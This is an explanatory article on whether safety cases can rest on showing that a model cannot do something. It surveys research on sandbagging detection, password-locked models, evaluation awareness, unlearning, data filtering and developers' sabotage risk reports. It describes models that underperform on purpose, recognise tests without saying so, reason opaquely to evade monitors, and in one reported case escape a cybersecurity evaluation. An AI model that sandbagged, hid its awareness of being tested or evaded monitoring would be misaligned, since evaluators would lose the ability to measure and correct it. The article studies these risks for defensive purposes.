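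When testing most skills, such as chemistry, evaluators can first show that a model is a poor deceiver and then take a low score at face value. They can't do this when testing deception itself. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a developer can't appeal to a model's inability to sandbag while testing it for the abilities that sandbagging requires. The argument would be circular, because the only reason to trust a low score would be the inability it was supposed to prove.

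An example shows how much evidence this destroys. Suppose a model with no skill at deception fails a deception test 95% of the time, and a skilled model that does its best fails 10% of the time. Let h be the chance that a skilled model hides its skill, and assume that hiding always works. A skilled model then fails with probability

h + 0.1 × (1 − h)

| Chance that a skilled model hides its skill (h) | Chance that it fails | How strongly a failure favours inability |
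|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 9.5 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 5 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 to 1 |

In the bottom row, a failure is very slightly better evidence of skill than of inability, because an unskilled model sometimes passes by luck and a skilled one never passes. The models that deceive best are also the most likely to hide their skill successfully, so a low score is the weakest evidence of inability for the most dangerous models.

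An inability argument is supposed to hold regardless of the model's propensities, but h is a propensity. To keep propensity out of the argument, evaluators need a method that measures a model's true ability even when the model is trying to fail.

### Does sandbagging happen unprompted?

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes developer-induced sandbagging, which people put into a model by instruction or training, from model-initiated sandbagging, which arises from the model's own learned objectives. Nearly all detection experiments use the developer-induced kind.

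Induced sandbagging could also occur outside a laboratory. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* compares a developer who hides a model's abilities from auditors to Volkswagen, which hid its cars' emissions. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a developer could also induce sandbagging by accident, for example if a shallow attempt to remove a dangerous ability only stops the model from showing it.

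The evidence for model-initiated sandbagging is thinner. Niyigaba and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models deliberately underperformed in controlled settings without being explicitly told to. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes a test for this tendency. Testers give a model ordinary data-analysis questions but tell it that the test measures the ability to falsify research. They also say that a model with more than ten correct answers will undergo training that removes abilities, and that this model already has ten. Because the questions are harmless, testers can separately measure how well the model does when it has no reason to hold back. They may have no such baseline on a real test of a dangerous ability.

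A drop in the score would show that the model is willing to sandbag, but not that it has done so on any real evaluation. The testers also tell the model that it must score low to stay in use, which is close to telling it to sandbag. There are few clear cases of sandbagging in ordinary use, but this is only mildly reassuring, because successful sandbagging would look like inability. In 2025 Taylor and colleagues thought basic monitoring would probably catch sandbagging by the models of the time.

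### Models with a known hidden ability

To test a detection method, researchers need a model they know is hiding something. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* introduced a way to make one by training a model to answer well when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The researchers could then measure the hidden ability by supplying the password, and check how much of it others could recover without the password.

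On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Fine-tuning on one subject usually unlocked others too, even when each had its own password.

When the researchers could recognise good answers but had none to demonstrate, reinforcement learning often worked. Its success depended on how good the model's visible answers were, because a locked model that almost never solved a maths problem produced few successes to reward.

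A password lock is a simple rule that researchers add late in training, so it may be easier to undo than a habit the model developed on its own. In a small experiment, models that had the lock from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that prompting and further training easily unlock the earlier locked models. They also report training a model that resists both methods much more strongly.

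### Can evaluators tell who is sandbagging?

Taylor and colleagues ran a blind test of sandbagging detection. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tasks unless they received a password. A second team estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging. An estimate counted as correct if it was at least 90% for a sandbagging model or at most 50% for an honest one. The second team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, then up to 80 more in which it could also train the models.

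| Model | What it did | Estimate before training | Estimate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on one task | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The investigators got one model right in the first round and two in the second. After the first round they were confident that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. Yew was a copy of a weak model they already knew to be honest, padded to look larger. They expected a bigger model to do better, so Yew's failures seemed suspicious.

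These numbers are too small to give a detection rate, and the scoring rules encouraged the investigators to exaggerate their confidence. The investigators also ran out of time to train Yew, or to train Oak on the task where it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues think this training would probably have corrected both verdicts, but they reached that view after learning the answers.

Asking a model whether it sandbags is unreliable. In an audit in *Did you lie?* (2026), several ordinary models answered eleven yes-or-no questions about whether they sandbagged. Llama-3.3-70B falsely admitted to sandbagging in three of its answers, the smaller Llama-3.1-8B did so in six, and three other models never did. In the auditing game, the sandbagging models were no more likely to incriminate themselves than the honest ones.

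Methods that look inside the model do not depend on its cooperation in the same way. Taylor and colleagues' investigators used probes, which are simple statistical tests, to look for a pattern of internal activity associated with dishonest statements. The probes correctly flagged Cedar on many tasks, but they also reacted to harmless quirks in an honest model, and the investigators didn't trust them enough to act on them.

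Noise injection makes small random changes to a model's weights. This would normally make a model worse, so a higher score suggests that something was holding the model back. Niyigaba and colleagues compared it with fine-tuning and with a method of their own, which finds the attention heads (components that pass information between words) whose coordination weakens most during sandbagging, and trains a small adjustment to them. The models in this comparison were sandbagging on instruction. The figures are accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

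| Model | Sandbagging | After noise injection | After light fine-tuning | After the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.3% | 33.0% | 64.9% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 56.5% | 57.1% | 70.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3% | 45.9% | 60.1% | 63.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5% | 40.7% | 74.5% | 76.8% |

Noise raised the score a lot in two models, a little in one and not at all in the fourth, so a score that stays flat under noise doesn't show that a model is honest.

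Fine-tuning did much worse on two Mistral models with a trained-in password lock. Full fine-tuning brought them to only 28% and 18%, while the new method brought both to 52%. Putting five solved examples in the prompt raised the scores to 58% and 51%, although the same technique had lowered Mistral-24B's score when that model was instructed to sandbag. The multiple-choice format may partly explain fine-tuning's poor results, since such questions also required far more demonstrations in the 2024 experiments. No method was best in every case, so an evaluator should try several and rely on the highest score.

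Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, edited small models while they were answering. At a well-chosen layer of the network, they replaced one internal value with the value it has when the model answers honestly. They measured recovery as

R = (edited accuracy − sandbagging accuracy) / (honest accuracy − sandbagging accuracy)

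so 0 means that the edit changed nothing and 1 means that it restored the whole ability. The edit worked in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. It failed at every layer in "circuit-broken" models, whose sandbagging comes from retraining that disrupts many layers at once. According to Tan and colleagues, an older way of steering internal activity also largely failed on models of this type in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter and colleagues. Tan and colleagues did unlock them by replaying the internal traces that a password leaves, but this requires a password to replay.

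Both 2026 methods also need examples of the model answering honestly, to compare with its sandbagging. Researchers who built the lock know how to get these examples, but an evaluator facing a model that sandbags for its own reasons may not know which answers, if any, are its best.

### Fine-tuning as the main remedy

Taylor and colleagues found it easier to remove sandbagging than to detect it. After training on a single correct demonstration, both sandbagging models reached their full performance. Some honest models improved too, so the method gave false alarms. One of them, Baobab, gained 10 points on a hard science test. Most of the models became nearly unbeatable at noughts and crosses because their opponent always played the same way, so they could repeat the winning game from the demonstration.

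An inability argument requires a score that reflects the model's real ability, whether the low score before training came from sandbagging, a bad prompt or a refusal. If the model passes after training, the developer can't claim inability, even if the model was never sandbagging. False alarms about sandbagging therefore take up the developer's time and may rule out a usable argument, but they don't make a dangerous model look safe.

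The method works because training penalises bad answers, which pushes a model that underperforms on the training tasks towards the demonstrations. Once the model does well on those tasks, it should find it very hard to fake inability on others of the same kind. In the example above, suppose training stops nine out of ten skilled models that would otherwise hide their ability. Then h falls from 0.5 to 0.05, and a failure favours inability by 6.6 to 1 instead of 1.7 to 1.

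This reasoning requires the training tasks to match the test. Redwood Research gives the example of a developer with ten dangerous tasks who trains on five and tests on the other five. If the model sandbags on only one of the ten, that task has an even chance of being in the test half, where the training may not affect it. In the auditing game, training on other tasks did not reliably expose a model that sandbagged on just one. In the 2024 experiments, training on one subject unlocked others, which suggests that the problem is smaller when the sandbagging is broad.

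Training and test conditions are difficult to match on long tasks, even when the developer has plenty of them. During training the model continues from a demonstrator's work, but during the test it continues from its own. Balesni and colleagues consider it an open question whether this difference could still allow an advanced model to sandbag.

The demonstrations also have to be at least as good as the model's best work. When *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* used answers from a weaker model as demonstrations, the locked model's performance rose above the weaker model's but often stayed far below its own hidden ability. According to the paper, this weakens conclusions from tests such as Anthropic's for Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

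Human demonstrators can partly compensate by working slowly. Redwood Research suggests that a person could spend a week on an action that an AI agent produces in five minutes. But a model's best method may not be a human one. On RE-Bench, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts, so training them to copy the experts could make them worse. Balesni and colleagues describe a model that solves physics problems best by simulation. If all the demonstrations use algebra, training would move it away from its best method.

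Demonstrations of deception would be especially hard to produce, because someone would have to manipulate volunteers as well as the model could. Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, but it has nothing to reward if the model never attempts the deception. Methods based on imitation may also become less useful in general. *an empirical study of methods for sfting opaque reasoning* warns that future models may reason in idiosyncratic English or without words, which would make their reasoning hard to demonstrate.

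Finally, the model must not be able to resist the training. Balesni and colleagues think deliberate interference with one's own training may be far beyond current systems, but would undermine capability tests if it emerged. Finke and colleagues' model shows that people can train a model to resist, but it is not evidence that a model could develop this ability unaided.

Fine-tuning replaces the assumption that the model is a poor deceiver with the assumption that it can't resist training. This is an improvement because a model could be good at misleading people and still have no control over how its weights change. Evaluators would need separate evidence for the new assumption, which a deception test can't provide.

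### Evaluation awareness

A model can't deliberately fail a test without recognising that it is being tested, so the ability to recognise tests, called evaluation awareness, is a useful warning sign. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates recognising a test from mentioning it and from acting on it, and models do these three things to very different extents.

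Frontier models can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance. AISI's results for two Anthropic models, which *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports, show recognition and mention moving in opposite directions:

| Model | Identified the test when asked afterwards | Mentioned it spontaneously |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.5% | 11.0% |
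| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.5% | 2.3% |

Anthropic has since released stronger models. The first column is also weak evidence of how well these two models could tell tests from real use without knowing how often they mistook real use for a test. Even so, someone who counted only spontaneous mentions would have thought awareness was falling. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that models very rarely mentioned being tested, and treated the count as a lower bound on awareness.

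This is a problem for monitoring, which Balesni and colleagues list as another way to rule out sandbagging. Evaluators read the model's reasoning during the test and look for an intention to underperform. This works if the reasoning is visible and means what it appears to mean. Balesni and colleagues judged that 2024 methods could not show such monitoring to be reliable for a model that can reason about scheming without writing anything down. AISI's figures concern awareness, not scheming, but they show that a model can recognise a test without any sign of this in its writing.

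Researchers disagree about how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews the evidence. In one study of open models, inserting thoughts about being tested had little effect on benchmark behaviour. In another, such thoughts made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on a safety test, and in a third they made models take covert actions less often. Models trained on documents about how evaluations work also scored as safer without mentioning a test, so the effect may occur even when a model shows no sign of awareness.

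Most of these results concern propensity, so they mainly threaten claims that a model behaves well. A model that recognises a capability test might just as easily try harder as fail on purpose. According to an analysis cited by Tan and colleagues, OpenAI's models were pursuing a higher score when they escaped a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. Training usually rewards success, so a model would need some other reason to fail deliberately. A high rate of evaluation awareness shows that sandbagging is possible but gives little evidence of how likely it is.

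Models may also recognise tests by fairly superficial features. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that, across 37 open models, the ability to spot a test depended largely on the test's format and came from training to follow instructions rather than from model size. If so, testers could reduce awareness by making tests look more like ordinary work.

### Testing from the bottom up

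Developers can avoid this circularity by starting with a model that is clearly too weak to sandbag. Its low deception score is trustworthy, and so is the score of a slightly more capable next model. Balesni and colleagues propose testing at regular intervals of general ability, so that evaluators see deception scores rise before any model can hide them. Evaluators would then investigate if a larger model scored lower than expected.

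Redwood Research adds that sandbagging is hard to hide. A model that does badly on only a few tasks will have an odd pattern of results, such as failing easy questions while answering harder ones. If it does badly on many tasks, engineers will try to improve it, and their training may remove the sandbagging by accident.

These checks depend on knowing what to expect. Evaluators can predict fairly well how a larger model will do at mathematics, but they have much less idea how well it should manipulate someone or fool a probe. Some abilities also appear suddenly, so a model could go from being unable to sandbag to sandbagging well between two tests. The series also has to begin with models too weak to fake their scores. A developer whose current model already recognises many of its tests can't start with that model and needs comparable deception scores from weaker predecessors.

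## Can training remove the harmful ability and keep the useful one?

Besides testing a model for inability, a developer could try to produce it, by training a harmful ability out of the model or by never letting the model acquire it. The developer could then explain in the safety case why the model fails, as well as show that it does. For instance, a model that was never trained on text about a pathogen would probably fail questions about it because it lacks the information.

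### Unlearning

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses a chosen ability. The developer collects a forget set, with examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, with examples of what it should keep. In the simplest method, further training minimises

L = L_retain − L_forget

Each L is a loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the text. Training therefore makes the model better at predicting the retain set and worse at predicting the forget set.

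*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test that became common for such methods and also provided the hazardous-knowledge scores in *Safetywashing*. According to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), it has about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, and researchers use MMLU to check what the model has kept. Each WMDP question has four possible answers, so guessing scores 25%.

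Li and colleagues also introduced an unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). When the model processes text from the forget set, RMU pushes the model's internal activity in certain layers towards a random direction. When the model processes text from the retain set, RMU keeps that activity close to what it was before unlearning.

Unlearning can lower a model's score a lot, but brief retraining usually raises it again. In *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), a standard method cut Qwen3-8B's score on the biology questions from 64.8% to 38.9%. Fine-tuning on 100 examples reversed 85% of that drop in 25 steps, bringing the score to 61.0%, and after 100 steps it was 64.5%. The paper's own method resisted retraining better, but the score after 100 steps was 58.4%, still much closer to the original than to chance.

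*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that fine-tuning on as few as ten examples unrelated to the forbidden subject restored most of the hazardous abilities that RMU had suppressed. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found that none prevented relearning when the attacker tried enough learning rates (the size of each training step).

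### Copying the behaviour into a new model

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that helps explain why the abilities return so easily. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to produce the same outputs as the English-only one, including on Korean text, until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. Its weights still held something useful for Korean that no longer affected its outputs, so ordinary testing could not have distinguished the two models.

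A new model with random weights, trained to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. This suggests a way to make unlearning last. The developer first uses unlearning to suppress the ability, then trains a new model with random weights to imitate the unlearned model on ordinary text, a technique called distillation. The new model learns the behaviour that the old one still shows, but mostly does not acquire the suppressed ability.

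Lee and colleagues tried this on a skill as well as on a language. They tried to make a small arithmetic model forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The best unlearning method left it with 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction problems and 1.3% on multiplication and division. A distilled version of the model relearned multiplication and division much more slowly than the model that had only undergone unlearning.

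Training a new model is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old one and repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN

where N is random noise, β sets the size of the noise, and α runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (nothing left of the old weights). A larger α takes more computation to repair but makes the ability harder to restore. At its strongest setting, the method resisted retraining as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% as much computation, and labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

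The results were weaker for hazardous knowledge. With Gemma-2-2B, the method slowed relearning of the WMDP material, but the MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they repaired the model on too little text, only 0.015% of the amount used in its original training.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can leave knowledge out of the training data instead of removing it from the model later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They used a language model to list terms from 24,453 papers on hazardous biology, then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of those terms. The strictest filter discarded every such document, about 8% of the original training set. A milder version, applied late in training,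 sent these documents to a classifier that kept the harmless ones. The filtered models trained on as much text as the unfiltered one.

Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, so O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a format in which the model never sees the options side by side, and the filtered models scored at about chance in it. Those models showed no apparent decline in general knowledge or common sense.

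Anthropic found a smaller effect when it used a classifier to filter out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). The score on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic calls this a 33% reduction because the unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above chance and filtering removed 2.9 of those points. Scores on ordinary science, prose and code did not fall significantly. The filtered model retained some of the hazardous knowledge, and Chen and colleagues left retraining for later work.

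Filtering whole documents discards useful text when the dangerous part is only a sentence or two. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. The largest, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored close to chance on two medical exams. Filtering made it slightly worse at biology and no worse at other subjects. An unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as this one with about one seven-thousandth of the training computation. It needed about one thirtieth to match a model trained with document filtering.

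Both kinds of filter worked better as the models grew, though Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses.

Some companies already filter their training data, but outsiders know little about how they do it. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it removed hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of its open-weights model. Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told the magazine that the companies "are incredibly secretive" about this part of their work.

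### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Filters make mistakes, and a mislabelled document teaches the model what the developer wanted to keep out. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, is less sensitive to such errors. It directs the learning from chosen text into one part of the network, which the developer later deletes. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version that works as follows:

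1. The developer reserves a small part of each layer for the forbidden subject.
2. When the model trains on text labelled as forbidden, only the reserved part changes.
3. When it trains on text labelled as harmless, the reserved part is switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.
4. When it trains on unlabelled text, the whole network changes as usual.
5. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

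Once the reserved part has begun to specialise, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled forbidden text. Shilov and colleagues demonstrated this by removing Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories. In one run, the training data included 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After they deleted the reserved part, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% as many.

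They then removed knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of general knowledge, it had less knowledge of biology than models trained on filtered data. The removal slightly reduced the model's general performance, by about as much as training with 5% less computation would.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each sensitive field its own module, so that a developer could switch fields on for trusted users and off for everyone else. They tested virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialised code. Removing a module worked about as well as filtering the training data and preserved performance in other areas. When half the training data had no labels, removing a module worked much better than filtering.

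These results are weaker evidence of inability than they may appear. Roland and colleagues score a model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to predict the text equally well. In the experiment with missing labels, the score on removed subjects was 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering. Even the better model predicted text on those subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training. Much of that is probably general skill with language, since the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened between 50 million and 5 billion parameters. But nobody tested whether the models could help someone make a virus, which is a different task from predicting a virology paper. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not applied the method to any Claude model and may never do so.

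### How much retraining restores the ability?

An inability argument holds only if the model still fails after fine-tuning, so a low score straight after unlearning is weak evidence of inability. The model may still have the ability, as a password-locked model does.

Retraining can distinguish a hidden ability from an absent one if the tester has a model that never learned the subject to compare with. Shilov and colleagues made this comparison by retraining their Wikipedia models on biology until each predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model:

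| How the model lost biology | Retraining steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| Deleting the reserved part | 350 | 92 million |

The model trained with RMU needed about a seventh as much retraining as the strictly filtered one, so it had kept most of its biology knowledge. Deleting the reserved part left a model that had to learn biology almost from scratch.

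An ability that a model lacks can still be easy to add through retraining, which is a separate problem for the safety case. The models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology, over ten times as much as models with the best earlier safeguards withstood. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this is not much in absolute terms, since anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run several thousand. They expect good training data to be harder for an attacker to get than computing power. Even the fairly harmless WMDP questions and papers cost more than $200,000 to produce.

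Retraining, like any fine-tuning, can teach a model something new, so *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that an evaluation should give the model as little new information as possible. Roland and colleagues limited this problem by retraining every model on the same sample of about half a million tokens. If the test is multiple-choice, a model might also learn during retraining that the longest answer is often right.

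Retraining matters less if only the developer can do it. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that none of the methods it tested survived fine-tuning, but that a company can reapply the unlearning with little compute whenever a customer fine-tunes a model through its service. This may be a good safeguard, but it belongs in a control argument because it depends on the company keeping control of the weights. Someone who stole them could fine-tune the ability back in.

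### Supplying the missing information

A model that lacks a piece of knowledge may still be able to use it when the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they were given the abstract. Shilov and colleagues expect the same of models whose knowledge has been deleted.

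Circuit breaking, an additional safeguard, helped here. It trains a model so that harmful text disrupts its internal processing, and models trained this way often failed even when they were given the answer. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

How much this matters depends on the harm. As O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, if an amateur can find the right paper with a search engine, a model that only repeats it adds little danger. A model that could combine twenty papers into a working plan would add much more, and filtering out the papers does not remove that ability. A developer whose product can search the web should therefore test the model with search on, and claim inability only for what it still cannot do.

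### Why biology and not deception?

Researchers have mostly used these methods on factual subjects because these are easy to define. Papers on reverse genetics contain distinctive words, experts can label them, and the WMDP questions already exist as a test. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this kind of precise knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents, so removing those documents removes the knowledge. By contrast, they report that filtering has given much less durable protection against propensities such as toxicity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds filtering more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

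Deception is an ability rather than a field of knowledge or a propensity, and its components appear throughout ordinary text. One component is theory of mind, which Keller and Eisenmann link closely to deception. A model can learn theory of mind from almost any novel, and needs it to explain a misunderstanding. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* suggests that models may learn persuasion from argument, rhetoric and emotional language. A filter could hardly remove these without making the model useless as a writer.

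Deception would also be much harder to label. "The bridge is safe" is a lie only if the speaker believes otherwise, so a classifier often cannot identify a deception from the words alone. The skill that Lee and colleagues removed was easy to label, because anyone can see whether a problem involves multiplication or addition. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) points out that removing a behaviour has to generalise beyond the listed examples, because nobody can list every instance. Removing deception would have to cover lies that look nothing like the examples without affecting harmless uses of the same skills, such as fiction.

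One experiment hints at the likely damage. *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025) identified a very small set of parameters that theory of mind in language models depends on. Disturbing these parameters also impaired the models' ability to understand language and keep track of context. The intervention was crude, and a more careful one might separate the abilities better, but the result is what one would expect if theory of mind relies on the general mechanisms that models use to read text.

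Cybersecurity is an intermediate case between biology and deception. It involves facts about particular systems, which a developer could filter out, but much of the rest is skill at reading and writing code. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking when it is so closely tied to defence. It is also unclear whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that a filter has passed as harmless. Roland and colleagues concede that there may be no way to cleanly separate harmful and useful abilities that overlap substantially.

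### An attempt on deceptive behaviour

*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) comes closest to a test on a social skill. Tang and Khanna asked two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models each question under neutral conditions and under pressure, such as an instruction to keep the user happy. Their forget set consisted of the cases in which a model answered truthfully under neutral conditions but falsely under pressure.

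The obvious remedy is to train the models to give their neutral answers under pressure as well. This removed almost all the deception but also taught the models to ignore their instructions, including harmless requests from the operator and requests to keep secrets. Keeping a secret and deceiving someone both involve holding back what one knows, so the training removed a useful behaviour along with a harmful one.

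Tang and Khanna then changed the training examples so that the model first acknowledged the pressure and then answered honestly. They also added examples of harmless instructions for it to follow. On new questions, deception fell from 50–67% to 1.0–2.5%. The models still followed instructions and kept secrets as well as before.

This result is encouraging about propensity and counts against the strongest claims that deception cannot be separated from intelligence, but it doesn't establish inability. Tang and Khanna describe their aim as changing when a model deceives, not what it knows. Ten steps of fine-tuning on deceptive examples could restore most of the behaviour. The same training was much less effective at producing deception on questions where the original model had been honest, so some of the original tendency to deceive had evidently survived. A hardened version withstood the ten-step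 attack but used context less well.

No published experiment appears to have removed a model's ability to deceive, persuade or plan strategically while keeping its useful abilities. For persuasion, the skill to remove is hard to define, because models persuade largely by supplying facts, and a model that had lost that ability would be bad at explaining things.

### Removing what a schemer would need to know

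Some researchers propose removing the facts that would help a model scheme while leaving its social skills intact. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out research papers that describe effective strategies for deception, sabotage and scheming. Rathi and Radford would also filter out information about how developers test models and monitor their reasoning. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* describes early work on how much popular training sets discuss such methods, with the hope of training models without that material. None of the three reports results.

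The proposal helps by turning part of the problem back into one about knowledge, where filtering works best. A model that knew nothing about monitoring would find it harder to plan around a monitor, which could support an indirect inability argument. But an agent working inside an AI company may find the same information in the company's code and documents, much as the filtered biology models found their answers in the abstracts. It might also work out from its situation that someone is watching. The developer would therefore have to test the filtered model with the documents and tools it will have at work, and test it again after retraining it on material about oversight.

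## Do developers' risk reports still rest on inability?

Nobody has a proven way to train deception out of a model, so developers have to argue that models with all the shared skills are safe. Anthropic has published the longest series of these arguments for real products, and METR has reviewed most of them. Their inability claims have narrowed as the models improved. In 2025 they covered much of what a saboteur would have to do, but by August 2026 they mainly covered what a model could hide.

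### The cases of 2025

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro relied on inability alone. Its researchers used five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and concluded that none of the frontier models they tested had a worrying level of either. But the scores were not all low, for example on the stealth test that involved steering people towards bad decisions.

Developers were already diverging on whether to claim that their models lacked dangerous weapons abilities. According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Google DeepMind denied that Gemini 2.5 Pro had such abilities because it did not "consistently or completely" help with the key bottleneck stages. That wording does not rule out partial or occasional help. Anthropic had stopped claiming inability for its strongest model, Claude Opus 4, which it said might have dangerous abilities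 and needed stronger safeguards. It said the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 remained below the threshold.

That October, Anthropic published its first full report on sabotage, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). It assessed the chance that the company's deployed models would act on their own in ways that substantially contributed to a later catastrophe, and rated it "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic (2025) was more confident that the risk was low for long covert campaigns than for single harmful acts, because a model running a campaign has to avoid notice repeatedly rather than once.

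METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low, partly because the models' capabilities were limited. Anthropic also wanted its assessment to cover future models within a stated scope. Inability is a weak basis for covering future models, because a new model may have the ability that the old one lacked.

### Claude Opus 4.6

By early 2026 Anthropic was finding it hard to tell whether its models had reached its threshold for automating AI research. It had therefore promised a sabotage report for every frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to rely on "difficult and subjective assessments of model capabilities". Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 fulfils that promise, but two of its four main claims are still about what the model can do:

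1. Anthropic's training methods are relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals that it pursues consistently.
2. An assessment using simulated scenarios, monitoring and outside testing found no evidence of such goals.
3. The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from that assessment.
4. The model's limited ability to reason opaquely (without writing its reasoning down) and to carry out complex long-term plans makes ambitious harm very difficult while safeguards are in place.

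The second claim depends on the third, because a clean assessment is weak evidence about a model that could have fooled the assessors. Anthropic considers the possibility that a model would avoid misbehaving for months after release so as not to be caught. It thinks this is very unlikely without earlier, clumsier failures as a warning. The reasoning resembles testing from the bottom up and, as Anthropic acknowledges, requires each model to be fairly similar to the one before. Anthropic also warns that the argument would not show that all its future models are safe.

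Anthropic's experiments with deliberately misaligned models offer some support. Models trained to lie about certain information usually admitted it when pressed, and a model with a hidden objective needed intensive extra training before it stopped readily confessing. But most of these models were weaker than Opus 4.6, and the finding is about how hard it is to produce a good liar by accident, so it doesn't show that a stronger model would lie badly.

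The part of the fourth claim about planning was already becoming hard to defend. Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that take a human specialist hours, and its own staff used it heavily. The report says that sabotage would be very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people closely reviewed what the models did, but "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior staff with little oversight. Anthropic and its customers want models to move towards the second situation.

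METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the report, dated 11 February and 3 March. According to the full review, METR's confidence in the model rested partly on weeks of deployment without a major incident. This is useful evidence about how the model behaves, but a developer cannot have it before deployment, and a model good at hiding misbehaviour would produce the same evidence.

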